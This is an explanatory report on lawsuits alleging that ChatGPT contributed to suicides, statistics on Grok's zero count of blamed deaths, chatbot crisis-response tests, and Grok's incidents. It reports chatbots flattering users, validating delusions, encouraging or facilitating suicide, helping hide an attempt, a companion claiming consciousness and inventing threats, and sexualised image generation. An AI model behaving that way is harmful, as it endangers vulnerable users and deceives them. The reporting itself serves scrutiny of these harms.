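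| The daughter of a Canadian woman | Her mother | June 2026 |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | His father | October 2026 |

On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the California cases (Murphy, 2026, *Order Re*). Coordination puts similar suits from different counties before one judge, who can decide the questions they share. Each family keeps its own case and must prove its own facts. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over.

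In their motion, the plaintiffs discussed eight of the twelve cases and counted five deaths among them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Some coverage overstated how many of the cases involved deaths. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) called all twelve wrongful death suits.

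Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks after his mother's estate sued in state court, and in April 2026 a judge let the federal suit continue alongside the state cases, The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

Lawsuits became more frequent in the summer. On June 11, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In July, a disabled California man with bipolar disorder sued over a suicide attempt he survived, according to Carroll's (2026) *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*.

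On one day in October, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents. The states may therefore be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

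Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits as of December 1, 2026, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. This is the most recent figure, but it is a count of lawsuits, not deaths, and several of the plaintiffs are alive. The nine suicides in the table are a minimum. The count excludes other deaths, such as that of a woman with epilepsy whose parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication, and suits over violence against others, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

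Even a complete count of lawsuits would be a poor guide to the number of deaths in which ChatGPT played a part. A family has to find the conversations before suing. Mathias Habib's parents waited three months for information while Lebanese police examined his devices. Many families would never think to look, or would not want to sue. On the other hand, a lawsuit is only an accusation, and some may turn out to be wrong.

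None of the death cases has reached a verdict, and no settlement appears to be public. It isn't clear when the first case will go to a jury.

### How ChatGPT could contribute to a suicide

Most of the plaintiffs describe a gradual process in which someone starts using ChatGPT for homework or companionship, begins to confide in it, and comes to rely on it more than on other people. The plaintiffs blame several features of the product, especially those of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May 2024.

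The feature they mention most is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust a model towards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with. Sycophancy can be dangerous if the user believes that life is pointless or that a relative is a spy.

OpenAI has admitted the problem. In late April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. It explained that it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update, so it can't have affected him, but it showed that serious sycophancy could get through OpenAI's tests.

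The second feature is memory. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on them in later chats, which makes it feel more like a friend. The Raines allege that it had stored Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline." If so, memory hurts OpenAI's defence, because it may have deepened his attachment and it gave the company information it could have acted on.

Safeguards can also weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of despairing messages can make it depart from the behaviour its developers trained it to follow. Its safeguards are therefore least reliable for the people who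 talk to it longest about suicide.

Finally, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too soon. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines say that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the November plaintiffs say that people inside OpenAI had warned that the model was "dangerously sycophantic". Evidence of such warnings would help show that OpenAI was careless, but the families would still have to show that more testing would have made a difference to the people who died.

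eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut off a conversation when a user talks about suicide. The Raines want it to end conversations automatically when a user discusses suicide methods. Someone with nobody else to talk to might feel abandoned if the chatbot stopped replying. But a chatbot can keep talking to a suicidal person without helping them die, and the Raines' most serious allegation is that ChatGPT gave Adam that help.

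### The Raine case from both sides

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that he told it about his suicidal thoughts in December. They say it sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and that it began discussing methods with him in January. After he survived an attempt in March, it allegedly advised him on how to hide the signs from others.

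Late that month he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that when he later worried they would blame themselves, ChatGPT replied that this did not mean he owed them his survival, and offered to draft a note. He died on April 11, 2025.

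The Raines also cite numbers from OpenAI's own monitoring in their complaint, which Tech Policy Press quotes. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

The 1,275 mentions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide crisis line would presumably count as one. The flags matter more because they suggest that OpenAI had software that could detect, while Adam was still alive, that he was in growing danger.

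OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It made roughly these arguments:

- ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it.
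- He also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported, and that they had ignored him.
- He broke the terms of use. Users under 18 need a parent's consent, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or get around its protections. OpenAI called this "misuse", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*.
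- The complaint quotes selected parts of the chats that need more context.

OpenAI's argument about its terms of use is its weakest. A rule against using ChatGPT for suicide does little to protect someone who is suicidal, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used its product. The rule could still affect how a jury divides the blame, but it is irrelevant to whether ChatGPT's replies made Adam's death more likely.

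The 100 referrals are a better argument because they show the safeguards often worked, but they don't cancel out the other replies. If a counsellor gave a boy a crisis line's number a hundred times and then talked him out of letting his family find out, most people would remember the last part. The referrals and the flagged messages come from the same conversations, so both sides' numbers may well be correct.

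Adam's history is OpenAI's strongest point, because if he was already at serious risk, he might have died even without ChatGPT. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely that was, because OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal. The public has seen the passages that his parents' lawyers chose and OpenAI's summary of the rest.

### What "because of" has to mean in court

In a civil case, a family has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, so a verdict against OpenAI would not prove beyond doubt that ChatGPT caused a death. OpenAI could also win because it owed no legal duty, so a verdict in its favor would not prove that ChatGPT didn't cause the death.

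The family has to prove cause in fact. In California, the jury asks whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. ChatGPT does not have to be the only cause or even the main one, so a history of depression doesn't defeat the claim by itself. For the Raines, the exchange in late March may be the best evidence of causation, because Adam had proposed something that might have led his family to step in.

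A further difficulty is that courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a free choice by the person who died that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court applied this rule to negligence when the person could still control the suicidal impulse. The court was more willing to impose liability on someone who had meant to cause serious mental distress. This may be one reason the Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct and not just recklessness. They now say OpenAI deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam died.

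*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) may be an even bigger obstacle. After a young man died by suicide, his parents sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no general duty to prevent a suicide. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is at most such a counsellor. The families could answer that the pastors had not helped the man die or designed a commercial product to keep him talking.

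Foreseeability seems to favour the families more. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is much harder to make about a user who typed his intentions into ChatGPT over several months and whose messages OpenAI's software flagged. OpenAI could still argue that an automatic score is not knowledge, particularly if no person read the messages.

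The families and OpenAI also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for harm the product causes even if the maker was careful. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict liability would not apply. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The families reply that they are complaining about design decisions, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate, and that a design can be defective.

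The closest precedent is a suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had used its app before he died by suicide. The company compared her suit to failed suits over music, films and video games, and argued that product liability does not cover ideas (George Mason University, 2026). In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, she had difficulty deciding whether the app was a product or a service. She treated it as a product to the extent that the claims were about its design, rather than the ideas and words in the conversations. The company settled in January 2026, so no jury tested her view, and her ruling does not bind California courts because she is a federal trial judge in Florida.

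If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families will lose their easiest way to win, but they could still try to prove negligence. To do that, they would have to show that OpenAI owed their relatives a duty of care and failed to meet it.

### How many users are in crisis?

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this comes to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

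OpenAI produced these figures by defining worrying conversations with the help of clinicians and using software to look for them in real traffic. It called the analysis preliminary and warned that small changes in method could change the figures greatly because such conversations are so rare. Software can mistake a novelist's research for a suicide plan, or miss someone who hints at one. Outsiders cannot check the figures without access to the chats.

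Even if the estimate is accurate, it measures distress, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Someone who writes to a chatbot about suicide may have been suicidal for years, and the conversation may have helped, made things worse or changed nothing. To measure harm, researchers would need to know what happened to these people afterwards and what happened to similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

The World Health Organization's figures imply that about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year, or roughly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Altman made a similar estimate of 1,500 a week in a September 2025 interview. ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population, so the true figure could be quite different, but it is almost certainly far larger than the number of lawsuits.

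A death after a conversation with ChatGPT is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it, because many such deaths would happen by coincidence. But ChatGPT has so many vulnerable users that if it made things even slightly worse on average, it could contribute to a large number of deaths without anyone noticing. It could also be preventing deaths, and those would never lead to a lawsuit. The nine alleged suicides are therefore little evidence of ChatGPT's overall effect, but the chat logs can show whether it behaved badly in a particular case.

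### What OpenAI has changed, and whether it works

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as its default model in August 2025, the month the Raines sued. The company said it had made significant progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance with GPT-5, according to Fortune (2025). Many users missed GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored access for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

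In late September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. OpenAI may also alert the parent if its systems and reviewers find signs that the teenager is in acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began to use software that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter rules if so. The Raines had asked for parental controls and for mandatory age verification, which is stricter than age estimation.

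The most detailed evidence that the changes work comes from OpenAI itself. Along with its October 2025 estimate, the company published tests of an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also said the model stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, where the old safeguards had been weakest.

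These are large improvements if the tests are good. But OpenAI wrote the tests and chose the standard, and the clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even with a 91% pass rate on hard cases, about one answer in eleven failed. With more than a million people a week in this position, even a much lower failure rate in ordinary use would affect many of them.

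Independent tests from that period were mostly too simple to settle the matter. In a study that Fortune (2025) covered in August 2025, ChatGPT and two other chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest of 30 questions about suicide, but were less consistent on slightly more indirect high-risk questions. The study used single questions, whereas Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months.

Mathias Habib's death in April 2026 is the most worrying sign that the changes were not enough. He was 15 and lived in Lebanon. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic emperor. In late March, Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. According to the suit, it did not end the conversation or alert anyone, and it romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents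 the family, says Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

If that is accurate, OpenAI will find it harder to reuse its defence against the Raines, that the boy was already ill. It also can't blame this death on an old model, because it had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT some weeks before Mathias asked that question, so he was almost certainly talking to a successor. For the same reason, the family can't use the hurried release of GPT-4o to explain those last conversations, and will need evidence about the newer model.

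Parental controls were available by then, but a parent has to see a reason to use them. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about his faith, and his father said, "We were not worried."

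## Has anyone died because of Grok, and what would a count of zero show?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly blamed Grok for a suicide or suicide attempt. No such case turns up in court filings, news coverage or incident databases, so Musk's statement about Grok fits the public record. But at least two men became seriously delusional while using Grok in the months before he testified. Far more people use ChatGPT, so Grok could be at least as dangerous per user as ChatGPT and still have no known deaths.

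Morgan & Morgan, a law firm with a financial interest in finding a case against Grok, does not seem to have found one. In *Grok Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), an August appeal for clients, the firm acknowledged that there did not seem to be a widely reported suit blaming Grok for a child's suicide. That statement does not cover adults or deaths that never led to a lawsuit.

Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a reprint of an April investigation by the British newspaper the Observer, gives a broader count. The reporters identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of wrongful death or serious psychiatric harm, and linked them to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. They listed none for xAI, although the main subject of their article became psychotic while using Grok.

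### Two men who became delusional

That man is Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England. He started using Grok to look for ways to earn money from home, and within days he was talking to it for hours at a time. Their conversations moved from websites and scratch cards to God and quantum mechanics. Grok agreed with whatever he said and built on it. Jim stopped sleeping, saw lines of code in front of him when he walked his dogs, and believed he was having a fatal brain haemorrhage. In April 2025 he entered a psychiatric hospital under the Mental Health Act, which allows compulsory detention. His doctors now believe his long use of the chatbot brought on a psychotic episode.

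Jim had been vulnerable before. He had smoked cannabis from the age of 13, had a brief heroin addiction in his twenties, and later received diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder. But he had never had psychosis or mania.

It took months for anyone to connect the episode with Grok. Jim's family had encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still, and the hospital let him keep his devices. He told Grok about his detention, then sent it nonsensical questions from the hospital, and it offered to "dive into this layered request with precision and clarity". If Jim had died that April, his family would probably not have blamed Grok, and no count would include his death.

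Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in his fifties from Northern Ireland, had a similar experience in August 2025, the month before Musk's deposition. According to a BBC investigation that Hiru News republished, he downloaded Grok out of curiosity and became "hooked" after his cat died. He lived alone, and PC Gamer reported that he was soon spending up to five hours a day with it. He talked mostly to Ani, one of Grok's companion characters.

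Ani told him that it could feel, and that he could help it become fully conscious. It claimed to have read the minutes of a meeting where xAI staff discussed him, and it named real people. It also said that a company in Northern Ireland, which does exist, was watching him. After about two weeks it told him that people were on their way to kill him and would make his death look like suicide. Hourican took a hammer out into the street at three in the morning, but nobody was there.

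Other things may have contributed. He was grieving, he occasionally smoked cannabis, and he says a large drone hovered over his house for two weeks, which seemed to confirm Ani's story. But he had no history of delusions. His case is better documented than most because he recorded many of the conversations and gave them to the BBC. xAI did not respond to the BBC's request for comment.

The OECD's incident database also lists the case, as *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026). Software wrote the entry's summary from press coverage, so it does not independently confirm the case.

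Musk may not have known about either man when he testified, since the press reported on them only in April and May 2026. Neither man died, so their cases don't contradict his remark, but they do show that people can have the same kind of crisis with Grok that several families describe in their suits against OpenAI. It was partly luck that nobody got hurt, since Hourican told the BBC that if a van had been outside that night, he would have smashed its front window.

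There may be more cases. The Human Line Project, a support group for people psychologically harmed by chatbots, had collected 414 reports from 31 countries by the time of the BBC's investigation. The reports involve all the leading chatbots, and some may well concern Grok.

### A suicide after a police investigation

Grok is connected to one suicide, though not in the way Musk meant. In July 2026 a woman in her twenties joined a proposed class action against xAI. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from a photograph taken when she was about 11, according to Michigan Public (2026). Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he had died by suicide in March, after police discovered the images.

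Accounts of the timing differ slightly. IBTimes UK's *Man Dies by Suicide After Using Grok AI* (2026) puts the death after his arrest, while Engadget's *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* puts it two days after a police search of his devices. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

The woman is suing over the images, and her suit includes no claim that Grok was to blame for the man's death. Counting his death alongside those in the suits against OpenAI would be unfair to xAI, because the families in those suits blame the chatbot's own replies. Someone could argue that the man died "because of" Grok, since without the images there might have been no investigation, but by that standard a car maker would be responsible for the suicide of a driver who faced prison after a fatal crash.

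### How surprising is a zero?

To compare the two chatbots, we need to know how many people use each. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, and 800 million by October, so it had somewhere in between in the month of Musk's deposition. Good figures for Grok are much harder to find, both for that month and for late 2026, partly because Grok is built into X. A count of its users may include both somebody who asks it once whether a post is true and somebody who talks to Ani for five hours a day.

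Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT has 20 times as many users as Grok, that families blame it for eight deaths, and that the two products are equally dangerous per user. We should then expect 8/20, or 0.4, deaths blamed on Grok. Statisticians normally model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing no events when λ are expected is e^−λ (e is about 2.718). With 0.4 expected deaths, that chance is e^−0.4, or about 67%. So we would probably see no deaths blamed on Grok even if it were exactly as dangerous as ChatGPT.

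Researchers often call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance. A count of zero is that surprising only if the expected number of deaths is at least about 3, because e^−3 is about 5%. With a ratio of 20 to 1, families would have to blame ChatGPT for about 60 deaths before Grok's zero would be surprising by this standard.

The actual counts for ChatGPT are three publicly reported suicides when Musk testified and at least nine in lawsuits by October 2026. The table shows the chance that Grok would have a count of zero at several user ratios, if the two chatbots are equally dangerous per user.

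| ChatGPT's users for each Grok user | Chance of no Grok deaths, given 3 for ChatGPT | Chance of no Grok deaths, given 9 for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 74% | 41% |
| 20 | 86% | 64% |
| 50 | 94% | 84% |

None of these is below 5%. If we count nine deaths for ChatGPT, Grok would need about a third as many users for its count of zero to be surprising. The evidence was weaker in September 2025, when only one death had led to a lawsuit. If we count only that death, Grok would have had a 37% chance of a zero count even with as many users as ChatGPT.

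The result doesn't depend much on which deaths we include. The Observer also reported the inquest of a 16-year-old from Hampshire who had asked ChatGPT for advice on suicide. If we add that death and Sophie Rottenberg's, neither of which led to a lawsuit, ChatGPT's total rises to 11, and the chance of a zero count for Grok at a ratio of 20 to 1 falls from 64% to 58%.

Allowing for chance in ChatGPT's count of nine deaths barely changes the result. If the products are equally dangerous and the ratio is 20 to 1, each death has a 20 in 21 chance of involving a ChatGPT user. The chance that all nine do is (20/21)^9, which is again about 64%.

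By the same calculation, Grok could be much more dangerous than ChatGPT and still have a count of zero. If ChatGPT has 20 times as many users and Grok were six times as dangerous per user, we would expect 2.7 deaths linked to Grok, with about a 7% chance of seeing none.

The zero is still weak evidence that Grok is harmless. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that Grok was harmless and that it was as dangerous as ChatGPT. A harmless Grok would certainly have no deaths, and an equally dangerous one would have none 64% of the time, so the zero should raise their estimate of the chance that Grok is harmless from 50% to about 61%. That is much less certain than Musk's unqualified statement.

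Google could probably have made the same claim about its chatbot Gemini in September 2025. In early October, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide. His father sued Google early in 2026, alleging that Gemini had drawn his son into an elaborate delusion and coached him through his death. Gemini was presumably no more dangerous in October than in September.

### What the sum leaves out

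The number of users is a crude measure of exposure, because the danger probably depends much more on how many hours vulnerable people spend confiding in a chatbot. People who ask Grok about posts on X are unlikely to come to harm. If they make up a large share of its users, we should expect fewer deaths than an estimate based on user numbers would suggest, and a count of zero is even weaker evidence that Grok is safer.

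Grok's companion character, Ani, is a reason to adjust in the other direction, because it invites the long, emotional conversations that seem to go wrong. If Grok's users spend more of their time in such conversations than ChatGPT's do, we should expect more deaths from Grok than its user numbers suggest, and a count of zero is stronger evidence that Grok is safe. It isn't clear how many people use the companions.

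It would help to know how many users of each product are in serious trouble. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the Observer found that OpenAI had not disclosed how it detected delusions, and a member of its wellbeing council called parts of this "opaque". Even if there were an estimate from xAI, it might not be comparable.

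Teenagers may be more vulnerable than adults, and they are also more likely to have parents who search their devices after a death. Three of the nine people in the suits against OpenAI were under 18, and a parent sued in seven of the nine cases. Jim and Hourican were both in their fifties. If a man who lives alone dies after weeks of talking to a chatbot, quite possibly nobody will ever read the conversations. So if Grok's users are older or more solitary than ChatGPT's, a smaller share of deaths involving Grok will become known.

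Journalists also know to look for ChatGPT. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article on early reports of delusions, noted that nearly all of a handful of cases involved ChatGPT, "the most widely used chatbot". We would expect that pattern even if all chatbots were equally dangerous. Press attention can then exaggerate it, because a family that has read about ChatGPT is more likely to check whether it was involved.

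Incident databases have the same problem, since they draw on the press. The OECD entry on Musk's accusation lists death among the types of harm and Grok among the AI systems involved. A careless search for deaths involving Grok would therefore count this entry, even though Musk's statement was that there had been none.

Lawyers have mostly been looking for clients who used other chatbots. TruLaw's *AI Suicide Lawsuit*, for example, offers free consultations for claims against OpenAI and Character.AI. Such advertising turns deaths that would have stayed private into public allegations, and until recently it did so mainly for Grok's competitors. Morgan & Morgan's page suggests that this is changing. If several firms advertise for Grok cases for a year or two and still find none, the count of zero will be better evidence.

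Lawsuits also take time to file. The Raines sued four months after their son died, and Mathias Habib's father took nearly six months, so some deaths from 2026 are probably still missing from the counts for every chatbot.

Some Grok users would have died by suicide even if they had never used it. If Grok had 40 million users (800 million divided by the illustrative 20), about 3,600 of them would die by suicide each year at the worldwide rate, so some people who used Grok have almost certainly died this way. Musk claims that Grok caused none of those deaths, but nobody has examined them. The comparison between the two products counts only allegations, so it cannot tell us how many deaths either one caused.

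Finally, the Poisson formula assumes that deaths are independent, which they probably aren't. A change to a model can affect millions of people at once, as OpenAI's overly flattering update did in April 2025. When deaths cluster, long stretches without any are more common than the formula predicts, which makes a count of zero for Grok even less surprising.

### What happens when every chatbot gets the same messages

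Tests avoid most of these problems. Researchers can play the part of a user in crisis, send several chatbots the same messages and compare the replies. The results don't depend on how many people use each product or which company newspapers are covering.

Luke Nicholls of City University of New York and colleagues there and at King's College London ran the most informative test so far. They invented a vulnerable user who became steadily more delusional over a conversation, and tried that conversation on five models: Grok 4.1 Fast, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The results appeared on April 15, 2026, according to 404 Media.

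Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini did badly throughout. They accepted the user's delusions, sometimes embellished them, and advised the user on how to act on them. GPT-5.2 and Claude were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing.

Nicholls considered Grok the most dangerous of the five. He told the Observer that GPT-4o would say yes to a delusion, while Grok would say "yes, and…", like a partner in improvised theatre. When the user described a hostile double in the mirror, Grok treated it as real and suggested a ritual to deal with it, according to Morgan & Morgan. When the user brought up suicide, Grok described death as a kind of liberation and invited the user to act. The researchers ran that prompt five times, and four of the replies were similarly encouraging.

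Nicholls thinks the cause is that Grok often classifies disturbing messages as role-play. Its safety filters then don't apply, and it never checks whether the user is actually role-playing. That would also explain what happened to Hourican, whose conversations with Ani read like a thriller in which he was the hero.

Five replies are a small sample. If they are independent, four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. But a safe chatbot should almost never encourage a user to die, so even 28% would be alarming.

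The comparison with GPT-4o is the most useful for judging Musk's claim, because many of the families suing OpenAI blame that model in particular. Grok did no better than GPT-4o and probably did worse, so if GPT-4o contributed to deaths, there is no obvious reason why Grok could not. The lack of deaths blamed on Grok may simply reflect its smaller number of users.

The test does not show how the two products compared on the day Musk testified, because GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default by then, and Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 came out later. Both companies have released newer models since the test. A good score also does not guarantee that a model is safe. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, told the BBC that the group had also heard from people who had spiralled while using the latest models.

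Grading such conversations is also hard. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the API, the interface that programmers use. One grader first thought that GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion because its language was so elaborate, but decided on rereading that it was just repeating itself. Another reply redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. A scoring system has to put such replies in one category or another, so small differences between models may be due to the grader's judgment. The gap between Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 in Nicholls's test seems too large to explain that way.

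Two later tests provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *DelusionEval* (August 2026) measures behaviours such as discouraging or facilitating self-harm. Its examples include a Grok 4 reply that scored 10 for facilitating self-harm, another that scored 9 for facilitating violence, and a GPT-5.4 reply that scored 10 for discouraging self-harm. These examples illustrate the categories, so they don't show how often each model behaves this way. They also compare an old Grok with a much newer OpenAI model, although Grok 4 is useful here because it was available when Musk testified.

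*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026) covers newer versions of both. The researchers had a language model play a suicidal teenage girl and gave the same opening message to Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested the products that the public uses, which is more realistic than testing through an API. In the conversations they chose as illustrations, GPT-5.5 and Claude recognized the risk in their first replies. Gemini later described a wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, without referring her to anyone who could help.

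Grok gave the girl crisis lines but validated her suicidal thoughts in the same reply. The Raines allege that ChatGPT did much the same in its replies to their son.

However, Grok's reply came at turn 20, while the GPT-5.5 and Claude examples are from turn 1. Nearly any modern chatbot can answer a first message about suicide well. Because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, it would be fairer to compare Grok's reply with GPT-5.5's twentieth.

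## What harms has Grok been blamed for?

When Musk testified in September 2025, Grok had already spread a racist conspiracy theory and praised Hitler, and xAI had put a flirtatious cartoon companion in an app that Apple's store rated for ages 12 and up. The most serious harm came around New Year 2026, when people on X used Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. One research group estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. As of early December 2026, regulators in Britain and the EU are still investigating, and at least three states and the city of Baltimore have sued.

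### Grok's record before the deposition

On May 14, 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa with people on X who had asked about baseball or other unrelated subjects. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are victims of organised extermination. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. Somebody at the company had told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, but xAI didn't say who. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

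Those measures did not prevent a worse incident less than two months later. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to Grok's account on X, rather than the language model itself. The update had restored old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so its replies to extremist posts tended to be extremist too. The faulty code ran for 16 hours, although xAI had promised constant monitoring. xAI removed it and said it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse.

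Musk attributed the July incident to Grok being too compliant and too eager to please. This is close to the sycophancy that families blame in their suits against OpenAI. A chatbot that takes on the tone of an antisemite might also take on the tone of someone in despair, so the incident pointed to a risk beyond racism.

In July, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after Grok generated insults about President Erdoğan. On September 19, the same month as Musk's deposition, the European Commission asked X for information about Grok, including its antisemitic posts, according to a Commission statement reprinted by IT-Online.

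xAI's next controversy was over something it had done on purpose. On July 14 it released Ani, the companion character who later told Adam Hourican that people were coming to kill him. Ani looks like a young woman from a Japanese cartoon. Users could raise an affection score by talking to her, and at a high enough score she would appear in lingerie. Another character, a red panda, had a foul-mouthed version that talked to a TechCrunch reporter about burning down a school. There was no fault for xAI to explain, since the characters mostly behaved as it had designed them. Campaigners against sexual exploitation objected that children could easily reach Ani.

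In August, xAI added a "spicy" setting to its image and video generator. A reporter for The Verge asked for pictures of Taylor Swift at a music festival, chose that setting, and got a video of her topless without asking for nudity. Business Insider reported in September that workers who reviewed material for xAI had seen users' requests for sexual content involving children. That month, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including xAI and OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions.

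Musk knew about some of this when he testified, because he had commented on the July posts and promoted the companions on X. None of these incidents involved a suicide, so they don't contradict his remark about Grok. But they were already good reasons to doubt that xAI put safety first.

### The sexual images of January 2026

According to Virginia's lawsuit, as described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025. Such an editor takes a photograph and a written instruction, and generates a new picture that keeps the person's face and much of the scene but changes whatever the instruction mentions. If the instruction is to remove someone's clothes, the editor invents a body, often a realistic one, because the photograph doesn't show what is underneath.

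On X, people could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Grok then posted the result publicly in the same thread, where the person and their followers might see it. Software for making fake nudes had existed for years, but users had to find it, often pay for it, and distribute the pictures themselves. Grok made and published the pictures in response to a single request, on a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

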